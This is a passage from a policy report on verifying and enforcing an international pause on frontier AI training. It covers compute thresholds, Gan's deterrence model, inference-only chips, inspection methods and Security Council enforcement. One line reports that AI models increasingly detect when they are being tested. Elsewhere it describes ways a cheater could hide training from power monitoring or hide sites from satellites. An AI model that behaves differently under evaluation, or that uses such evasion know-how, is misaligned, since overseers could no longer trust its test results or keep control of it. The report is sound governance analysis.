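Barnett describes two ways that falling compute requirements weaken an agreement. Inside monitored data centres, developers could train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, so the parties would have to lower it. Outside them, clusters too small to declare would become large enough to train such a model. The MIRI draft bans training at 10²⁴ FLOP, and training below 10²² FLOP escapes all oversight. Training a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² FLOP in just over four years at the threefold rate, or in about thirteen months at the sixtyfold rate. The draft's limit includes a wide safety margin, so this would not mean immediate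 disaster, but the same improvements would be using up that margin. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

Developers can also substitute inference for training. A model that reasons for longer, or makes many attempts at a problem, can match one that had more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses repeated inference. A saving of that size would bring the capability down to MIRI's limit without any improvement in training methods. The draft would not prevent this, because it lets people run existing models for as long as they like. Barnett's partial answer is that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters,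 which inspectors would be watching anyway.

### What limits on research could change

Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) had been more tentative in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, writing that such restrictions might be necessary, depending on how capable AI had become.

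The table shows that if such limits cut the yearly improvement from three times to one and a half, a forbidden project would still need nearly 20,000 chips after four years, instead of 1,235. It would take 22 years to fit on sixteen chips, rather than 8. Lowering the limit on undeclared clusters from sixteen chips to four would gain only about fifteen months at the threefold rate. Anyone who wants a halt to last for decades therefore has to slow research down.

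But limits on research don't undo the algorithmic progress already made. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas he thinks governments could recover from weak deterrence or a refusal to allow inspections. If enforcement lapsed for a year, progress at the threefold rate would cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds, and the number would stay down after enforcement resumed.

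The limits are also hard to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having inspectors review training runs for new methods, but concedes that this works only on monitored chips. People could still develop and use a method in a secret data centre. Barnett sees one advantage for the inspectors. Few people can advance the frontier, so a secret programme would have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. That advantage would largely disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

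### A trained model cannot be shown to be gone

Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but the finished model can run on a single cluster of a few chips. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen could hold the weights. That is fewer than the sixteen that can go undeclared under the MIRI draft.

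A government could therefore delete a dangerous model in good faith and have no way to convince its rivals that it had. Training leaves many copies of the weights, because developers keep instances on different chips and save checkpoints (snapshots of the partly trained model) throughout the run. Tamper-proof logs would not fully solve this, because someone could still reconstruct the weights from physical signals the hardware gives off. Barnett notes that this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. He calls verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem".

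This makes even a short lapse in policing serious. If inspectors missed one six-month training run, closing the data centre afterwards would not undo it. The parties would have to start monitoring what the developer ran on its chips and watch for attempts to move the weights. Barnett warns that even this might fail, because someone could have copied the weights before the surveillance began. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that, because running a model takes so few chips, monitoring inference for forbidden research would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

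Barnett concludes that never training a dangerous model would cost far less than containing one. His definition of a dangerous model includes any that could substantially help to build a harmful one, such as a model that automates AI research, since that could drive rapid progress through inference alone. Like the MIRI draft, he assumes that today's models do not meet this definition.

### Gan's model of a pause between two rivals

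A halt on training would not by itself stop companies from building data centres to run existing models. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an unreviewed preprint from November 2026, the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan works out how this growth in compute would affect a pause between two rival countries. He has in mind a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause for five years from 2035. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says he checked all the output himself.

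In the model, capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leading country working at full speed goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because extra compute brings diminishing returns.

A second country, the follower, starts six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. At first it supplies 81% of the follower's progress, but it fades as the gap narrows, and the follower has to cover the last stretch by its own slower research. A leader that stops will thus stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests. If *G* is the gap, *δ* is the share of it that diffusion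 closes each month and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, then the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ* months, where *u* = *δG* ÷ *a*.

This simple version holds *a* constant. The ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research is *u*. When *u* is 4, diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, and catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. In the full model, research accelerates, and Gan chose the settings so that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up.

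Now suppose both countries pause. Neither advances, so the gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. A follower that secretly resumes after two years has four times the research capacity it had at the start. It overtakes the leader, which is still paused, in 5.74 months instead of 12. The catch-up time falls by about half rather than three-quarters because diffusion does not speed up with compute.

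The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme, which Gan sets to zero in his main example. Even with no restart delay, an inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret project would be adequate on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later, when the follower could catch up in 8.61 months.

### What deterrence would cost

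Governments also have to be willing to pay for the inspections. Gan assigns each government a value of 2.5 if both hold back, 1.0 if both race openly, 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival fails to respond, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development, and both countries are back in the race, which is worth 1.0. If the probability of discovery in time is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. Once *p* reaches 32%, cheating is no better than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement.

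Monitoring turns up evidence of a secret project at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383 for that chance to reach 32%. If the window halves, the parties need twice as much monitoring to keep the same chance.

Each unit of *m* lowers a government's payoff by 27. Since restraint is worth only 1.5 more than racing, neither government will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by this maximum gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, deterring cheating lowers a government's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

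| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement is worth keeping only until month 18.9, when the window falls to its critical length. By month 24, both governments would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for the monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, they could continue until month 31.8 of a planned 36. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up, and Gan's calculation no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would never agree, because they would need a window of 13.8 months, which they don't have even at the start. If the leader takes two months to restart, the agreement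 is worth keeping only until month 10.9.

These figures are for deterrence, which is a weaker goal than prevention. If there is just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, a government that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of succeeding. If both governments bought as much monitoring as they were willing to pay for, an attempt on the first day would succeed about half the time. Cutting the success rate to 5% would take about eight times as much monitoring as deterrence does, and more than four times the most they would buy. The MIRI team thinks a single breakout could be fatal, so the success rate matters more to them than the deterrence threshold. Their kind of agreement therefore needs either governments that value it far more than Gan's do or much cheaper monitoring.

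### How far to trust the dates

Gan's dates are not forecasts, because the values in the example depend on how much each government cares about survival and strategic control, and he says that no evidence guides either number. In the model, there are only two countries, every finding of cheating is true, and a government that has begun to cheat cannot stop or renegotiate. Gan also leaves out the risk that inspections reveal military secrets. Cooperation might be easier than in the model if the agreement is renewed repeatedly, and false alarms might make it harder.

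Another assumption is that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a leader that pauses for all three years while the follower cheats is overtaken for a time but still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. A government that cared only about reaching the top first would have less to fear from this follower, and the follower would have less to gain from cheating.

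The result also changes if the governments recognize the full danger in Gan's scenario, which is an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At that level of risk, the leading country would at first rather fall behind than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter the other. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous and the threat more believable. In this case, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

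ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, close to the six months Gan uses as an input. It also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so quickly, which is consistent with Gan's view that diffusion matters a great deal.

Gan's follower looks too weak in its own research, however. It does only as much as the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Epoch AI estimates that China has 10% of the world's AI compute and the United States has 72%, which would put China's at about 14% of the American total. If Chinese developers used their compute as productively as American ones, Gan's results for stronger followers suggest that the agreement would stop being worthwhile between months 2.5 and 8. Cutting the cost of monitoring would then matter even more. At half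 the cost, two countries with equal compute and a six-month gap could at least begin an agreement.

The direction of the result is more certain than the date. In every variation Gan tried in which the parties had any time to respond, that time was shorter after two years. It shrinks because compute grows, so an agreement that also capped chip production, as the MIRI draft allows, would slow the decline. Gan suggests adding safety research to the terms as well. If both countries did the same verified amount of it during the pause, restraint would be worth more to them, and in the main example the agreement could last until month 25.5.

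### Setting the limit by breakout time

The parties could also base their limit on breakout time, which is how long a skilled, well-funded team would take to get from the most capable AI the agreement allows to a dangerous system. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same idea, aiming to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. If the parties to an AI agreement needed a year to discover and stop a breakout, they would set the limit low enough that a breakout would take longer than a year.

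Such a limit may have to be surprisingly low, because capable models speed up work on their successors. In Gan's calibration, a country at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and about three to cover the second. If a country paused at the halfway point and then resumed at full speed, the other side would have about three months to respond.

Breakout time also depends on how many chips a cheater could use, so the parties could permit better models if they allowed fewer chips, or the reverse. Setting limits by breakout time is more flexible than fixing a number of FLOP, and it directs attention to the time inspectors need.

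The approach is weak because nobody can measure breakout time for AI. Nuclear experts can calculate how fast a given set of centrifuges will enrich uranium, but, as Barnett points out, AI developers don't know what a system will be able to do until they train it. The parties would need a wide margin, perhaps aiming for three years of breakout time to be reasonably sure of one. If existing models already left too little time, governments might want to delete some of them, but they could not prove to one another that they had done so.

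### Lowering the limit as methods improve

Breakout time would shrink whenever someone found a more efficient method, so the parties would have to keep tightening the rules to restore it. Under the MIRI draft, they would review the whole agreement every three years. In that time, the compute needed for a given system would fall 27-fold if it fell threefold a year, and 216,000-fold if it fell sixtyfold a year. The technical body's power to propose new thresholds between reviews would therefore matter much more than the reviews. The parties could also require faster detection as the pause goes on or schedule an earlier restart, as Gan suggests.

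Lower limits are harder to enforce because they apply to more people. A rule about clusters of 10,000 chips affects a few large companies and governments, while a rule about ten chips also affects universities and small firms. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, raise the possibility that every policy of this kind has a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it. If so, adjustable limits would postpone the breakdown, and the length of the delay would depend on the research limits.

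### The hardwired pause

Governments could also order companies to use all their chips for something other than training. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests this as a stopgap, with companies using all their compute for inference. But the chips could still train models, so a company could ignore the order and start a training run on the hardware it already had. Inspectors would therefore have to keep watching every large cluster.

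More than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions want to build the restriction into the chips instead. Their working paper, released in early October 2026, proposes a "hardwired pause". Three of them, Fithian, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised it in an article in Mint. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. In the meantime, governments would find and register the existing chips and check that nobody was training with them. Once enough inference-only chips were available, owners would phase out the old ones.

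Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training needs. Designers could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety standards. The most restrictive design builds the weights of one approved model into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but they don't appeal much to buyers because developers replace their models so often. A pause would largely remove that drawback. Scientists who needed to train models could use the old chips in a few internationally supervised centres, for work they declared in advance.

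The plan would considerably slow the decline in Gan's model. During an ordinary pause, the compute that a cheater could use for training keeps doubling, but under a hardwired pause it would shrink as the old chips were retired or wore out.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday claim that governments could keep the pause going for ten years or longer, but that this depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If matching Astra takes 100,000 chips today and efficiency tripled every year, it would take only two chips after ten years. To keep the requirement above 1,000 chips for a decade, the parties would have to hold efficiency gains below about 1.6 times a year. A more powerful system that needed ten times as many chips would gain only about two more years at the threefold rate. A decade is therefore plausible only if the pause also slows research dramatically. It might, since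 researchers would lose most of the hardware they use to test new training methods. But they could still use approved models to help devise those methods, and then try them on hidden chips.

Eichengreen and colleagues base their case for enforcement on the size of the task. They say that getting significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that a cheater would have to keep persuading the world throughout that all of those chips were doing something else. They accept that such training gets easier to hide as it becomes more efficient. They also warn that countries may not keep to the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips.

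That census would have to be very thorough. Stanford estimates the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so a count that missed only 1% would leave 171,000 unregistered. If they were scattered among hundreds of owners, they would pose little danger at first, but a government that hid them all in one place could attempt a frontier training run. Fithian expects tax and sales records to reveal most chips, because a business that buys $10 million of equipment will normally report it to claim the deduction. A government hiding its own chips would have no such reason to report them.

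The hardwired pause would reduce policing without ending it. Governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly for as long as the pause lasted, though there are few of these factories. The burden would be heaviest in the first years, while the old chips were still running and inference-only chips were scarce. Fithian says the tools for checking the old chips are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable.

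## What would inspectors have to watch, and what could they miss?

Under an agreement like the MIRI draft, inspectors would count existing AI chips, track new chips from the factory, check what declared data centres are running, search for undeclared sites, and look for signs of forbidden research. Someone planning to cheat would exploit whichever of these tasks the inspectors did worst. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts a system's chance of catching a violation at roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching forbidden training in a declared data centre but a 30% chance of finding a secret one, a careful cheat would build a secret one and face only a 30% chance of being caught.

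In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) set inspectors three goals: locating AI compute, confirming that nobody is using known compute for a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model are authentic. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the policies in eight existing proposals by whether they aim to prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bring new chips under monitoring, or find hidden chips. They expect that as forbidden projects get smaller, inspectors will fail first at finding hidden chips.

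### Counting the chips that already exist

Most simply, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras that would show anyone removing them. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start this immediately if they let the inspectors in. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives both periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres its top grade for readiness, meaning that no technical obstacle remains.

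The same paper gives its lowest grade to chips that report their own location. Such a chip would answer timed signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would show roughly where it was. Owners would not have to let anyone in, and the chip might reveal only its general area. But the method depends on the chip's protection against tampering, which is still inadequate.

Inspectors would need one very thorough count at the start. After that they could check random samples against each 90-day update of the register.

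Public information gives some idea of how complete the first count of chips might be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and the other 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million (5% of the total) unaccounted for. An inspectorate with access to sales records should do better than researchers using public sources. It would need to, because a million chips is up to ten times the number Fithian thinks OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra.

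### Following new chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track every new AI chip to a declared facility, as the MIRI draft requires, because so few plants make the chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates tracking shipments through manufacturers as ready, and inspecting the plants as needing significant work.

Inspectors have to monitor chip plants continuously. Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's 2026 output works out to about 63,000 H100-equivalents a day, so the output of a single unmonitored day could supply a cluster big enough for a serious breakout. If a plant has to close because inspectors cannot monitor it, rivals can confirm the closure from satellite images and electricity use.

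Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because the plants are too large and complex. That would change if simpler chips became good enough for a forbidden system. Even then, they expect the factory to be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

If inspectors tracked every new chip, a hidden site could only use chips made before the agreement. Inspectors would then need to search for such sites mostly in the agreement's first years, unless smugglers got new chips past the tracking.

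### Checking what declared data centres run

Declared sites are easier to police than undeclared ones. Inspectors know where the chips are, the owner has agreed to let them in, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power as a reliable last resort. The more sophisticated methods are meant to let hospitals, companies and everyone else keep using AI in the meantime.

Most of these methods contribute to what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The operator confidentially declares each job its chips have done. Inspectors rerun random pieces of that work on computers both sides trust and compare the results. They also check that the declared jobs add up to nearly all the work the chips could have done. The unexplained remainder must be too small for a forbidden training run.

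A strict compute limit is much harder to check than a loose one, even if inspectors can go anywhere, because they have to account for more of what a site did. In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. At the efficiency the MIRI team assumes, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI limit, takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or just under 4% of the month. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 96% of the site's chip-hours, and for 99.6% at a site with 100,000 chips. Over several months, the required share would be even higher. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, the smaller site would need more than three years at full capacity to break it.

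Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance by itself, so the others would provide backup.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Present chips are not secure enough, and owners might have to replace them |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
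| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs | Measurements are imprecise, and analysing them takes trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

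The scheme covers only the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban, so the scheme would not fully enforce that draft even if all six layers worked.

The three technical layers also need a lot of development. Chips with better built-in security would offer the clearest view of what they run, but replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has several times that many. Network taps and sensors can be added to existing chips, but keeping the margin of error small might require making and installing a separate device for each of millions of chips.

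Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. Scher and Thiergart favour a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* found no consensus on whether such hardware could work between rival states. The most optimistic experts it cites expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for one family of these devices in 2024 and another $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025, which together is less than even the optimists' budget.

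### What a power meter can show

During ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle in step, so the site's power use rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that tracks this rhythm in a whole facility's power supply, even when its pace drifts, using only two meter readings a second. In simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at sites that had declared only inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That was within four percentage points of the best any test could achieve.

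They also tried eight ways an operator might hide training. One worked, and in its strongest form it concealed the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, however, the detection method caught at least 87% of such runs, with the false-alarm rate down to 0.1%. In small-scale tests, hiding training this way also took 93–267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

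These are good results for a cheap instrument, but they come from simulations, and real data centres may be messier. If inspectors ran the day-long test every day at 1,000 honest sites, they could expect about one false alarm a day. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous evidence by first asking for an explanation, then investigating, and later demanding a temporary pause. The method distinguishes training from inference, but it does not separate the small training runs the MIRI draft permits from forbidden ones, so inspectors would need other evidence wherever both were possible.

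Scher and Thiergart suggest making large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognise them. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text answers could get out, but the groups could not exchange the huge volume of updates that efficient joint training requires. This would take only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would never have to see the code, but they would have to keep checking that the outside connections stayed slow.

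Inspectors could also test the models themselves, since an unexplained jump in ability would suggest forbidden training or research. To keep both the model and the test questions secret, the parties could use confidential computing, a hardware feature that runs only an agreed program and reveals only its result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined. But current chips may not withstand an attack by a state. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so their scores can only justify further investigation.

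### Inspectors, whistleblowers and interviews

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments don't have to wait for any of this technology. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question employees, examine the hardware, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Most AI companies already collect this information for their own purposes, and inspectors could use AI systems to search it.

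Inspectors inside a company could check rules that a power meter cannot, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research on their own. Choussat and Khoja don't estimate how many inspectors this would take or what it would cost, but they are probably right that a company would struggle to hide a large project from people with this much access. If the company's government were helping to hide the project, however, inspectors would need to check the company's logs against independent measurements.

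Employees are another source of evidence. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues note that these lists probably leave out many others who could report a violation, such as data centre staff. Suppose, for illustration, that each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 95% with 300 people and 26% with 30. A government that chose a small, loyal team and watched it closely could reduce the chance further.

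Whistleblower programmes need little preparation. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has declared, so that they can spot false claims. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person. Rewards might help. An American programme for reporting financial misconduct pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

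Interviews are just as easy to start but harder to interpret. Someone may contradict a colleague by accident, and a polygraph would not reliably show whether they were lying, because scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Both methods will also become less effective if AI systems take over the work of researchers and engineers, because fewer people will know what a project is doing.

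### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellite images are the obvious way to look for a secret data centre, since they require nobody's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that they reliably reveal sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents (around 10 megawatts) or more. A site that size needs a large cooling plant, which looks odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites use the same kind of equipment as ordinary commercial buildings, so satellites could miss them.

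The table compares this with how long a site would take to exceed a limit, at the efficiency the MIRI team assumes. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI draft's limit.

| H100-equivalents | Power use | From the outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |
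| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling plant unusual for the building's size | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 317 years |

Inspectors could therefore rely on satellites to enforce a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but not the lower MIRI limit. Satellites should reveal any single site that could break the 10²⁷ cap within three years, unless someone tries to hide it. The MIRI draft requires inspectors to know about clusters of more than 16 chips, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites can be expected to reveal. Scher and Thiergart accept this, and would have inspectors rely mainly on tracking chips and the factories that make them. They add that developers may learn to train one model across many sites, which would make the size of any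 single building less informative.

Electricity records could narrow the search if utilities cooperate. But between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and other factories have a similar steady load. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and at that level millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone look much the same on a meter.

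Koopmanschap and Barten put the breaking point for finding hidden sites, below which enforcement fails, at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The figure is based largely on one open-source classifier of satellite images, which identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the real breaking point could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than researchers using public images can.

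Deliberate concealment could let larger sites escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The only firm upper limit they give is the number of chips missing from the count, so an accurate count matters a great deal. The risk also grows as better methods reduce the number of chips a forbidden project needs, bringing it closer to a size that inspectors could miss.

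Military sites are the hardest to check. A government can ban flights over them, vet everyone who works there and refuse entry to foreigners, and it would do this whether or not it was hiding anything from AI inspectors. Refusing to admit inspectors is less suspicious there than at a commercial data centre, because every country keeps rivals out of its weapons laboratories. Satellites may still reveal a large building and its power supply, but not what the computers inside are for. Inspectors would have to depend on chip records, defectors and intelligence agencies.

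### Has forbidden research stopped?

Research leaves even less evidence than a small data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than the equivalent of 8 H100s. The paper identifies no way to find all clusters that small. The MIRI draft would let anyone own up to twice that much computing power without declaring it.

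The paper lists 28 measures that governments could use. It considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the most effective ways to uncover secret projects, and it also suggests search warrants and sting operations, in which an agent pretends to recruit for an illegal project. Companies that declare themselves could have inspectors in their offices and submit research plans in advance. They could also let an AI system read all their code and alert a human only when it found something forbidden. Inspectors would have to run this code review continuously and make sure that nobody bypassed it. One inexpensive measure would be for five or more employees from different departments to periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research was under way, though the paper acknowledges that this would not stop a competent cheat.

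Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so researchers eventually need to test them on bigger clusters, which are easier for inspectors to find. Most people also obey the law, and the paper gives a speculative guess that making this research a crime would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. That reduction depends on whether researchers believe that governments will enforce the ban. A government running its own secret programme would presumably protect its researchers from prosecution.

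If AI systems did the research, inspectors would have few scientists to follow, but people would object less to intensive surveillance of AI systems than of scientists. The paper reaches no firm conclusion about how easily countries could verify limits on research, and describes secret data centres as the hardest challenge.

Surveillance of research could also do harm, because a government could use the same powers to suppress legitimate science or harass its opponents. This risk is small for whistleblower channels and large for software that monitors everything on a researcher's computer.

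### The secrets that inspection would expose

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but the same information can help a rival attack or overtake the side that reveals it. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would benefit from one.

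AI companies have secrets to protect, including model weights, training methods and their customers' data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as the location of data centres or the amount of compute, could reveal strategic information. If inspectors attached a device to every chip, it could also be used for spying or sabotage.

Engineers have proposed several ways to limit what inspections expose. Meters and limits on connections reveal little about the work a chip is doing. Confidential computing can give an inspector the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. For the most sensitive checks, rival governments could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, where the inspecting side controls the computers and the other side controls what information leaves the building. Both sides could examine the design of every monitoring device and take random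 samples apart. None of these methods is fully dependable yet. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in the security technologies that it and AMD use for confidential computing and similar purposes.

Choussat and Khoja accept the exposure because, they argue, AI companies already leak so much through departing staff, published research and espionage that admitting a rival's inspectors would change little. This is plausible for many commercial secrets, but leaks would matter more during a pause than they do now. If inspectors took home the leader's methods, the follower in Gan's model would catch up sooner, leaving less time to respond to a breakout. That makes the technical replies worth developing, even if governments begin with whole-lab inspection.

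They help much less at military sites, where letting inspectors in to install a meter may reveal too much. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so governments may be willing to declare that a military data centre exists, but letting a rival check what it runs is a bigger step. Baker and colleagues suggest that other governments could treat a refusal as a violation in itself, but those governments would be acting without knowing whether the one that refused had cheated.

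## What could be done about a country that refuses or cheats?

If a government signs an AI agreement and then cheats, the other parties can impose the penalties it accepted when it joined. But the agreement does not bind a government that never consented to it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state without that state's consent. Under Article 35, an outside state must accept any duty expressly and in writing. An outsider that trained a model above the MIRI draft's limit would therefore not be violating the agreement.

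Governments could make the limits apply to a country that refuses or cheats. They could get the UN Security Council to order it to comply, develop the limits into customary law, or make trade conditional on compliance.

### Orders from the Security Council

Almost every country has already agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, because Article 25 of the UN Charter commits all 193 UN members to do so. If the Council determines that something threatens international peace, Chapter VII allows it to order sanctions or authorise force. A decision of this kind could apply limits on AI to every country, including those that had not joined the agreement.

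The closest model is Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. The Council had mostly used Chapter VII to respond to particular crises, but this resolution set general rules for all states, much as a treaty would. States must not help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, must make it a crime for them to try, and must control related materials at home and at their borders. A committee collects reports on what each government has done. A similar resolution on AI could require every state to register large clusters, license training runs and control chip exports.

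Copying Resolution 1540 exactly would leave a large gap, because the resolution defines a non-state actor as someone acting without the lawful authority of any state. A government would have to stop an unlicensed company, but it could license that company or run the project itself. The resolution also sets no automatic penalty for a state that ignores it. When it was adopted, some governments objected that the fifteen-member Security Council should not legislate for the whole world.

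The veto is a more serious limit. A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can block it. Even if the United States and China both backed limits on AI, any of the other three could veto the resolution. No permanent member would vote for measures against itself, and each can veto measures against its allies.

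When the permanent members agree, the Council can act quickly. It imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990. General rules take longer. President George W. Bush called for what became Resolution 1540 about seven months before the Council adopted it. In Gan's model of a pause, the response window is long enough for that delay on the first day, but after two years it is under six months. The parties would therefore need to have the resolution in place before anyone cheated.

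### Customary law

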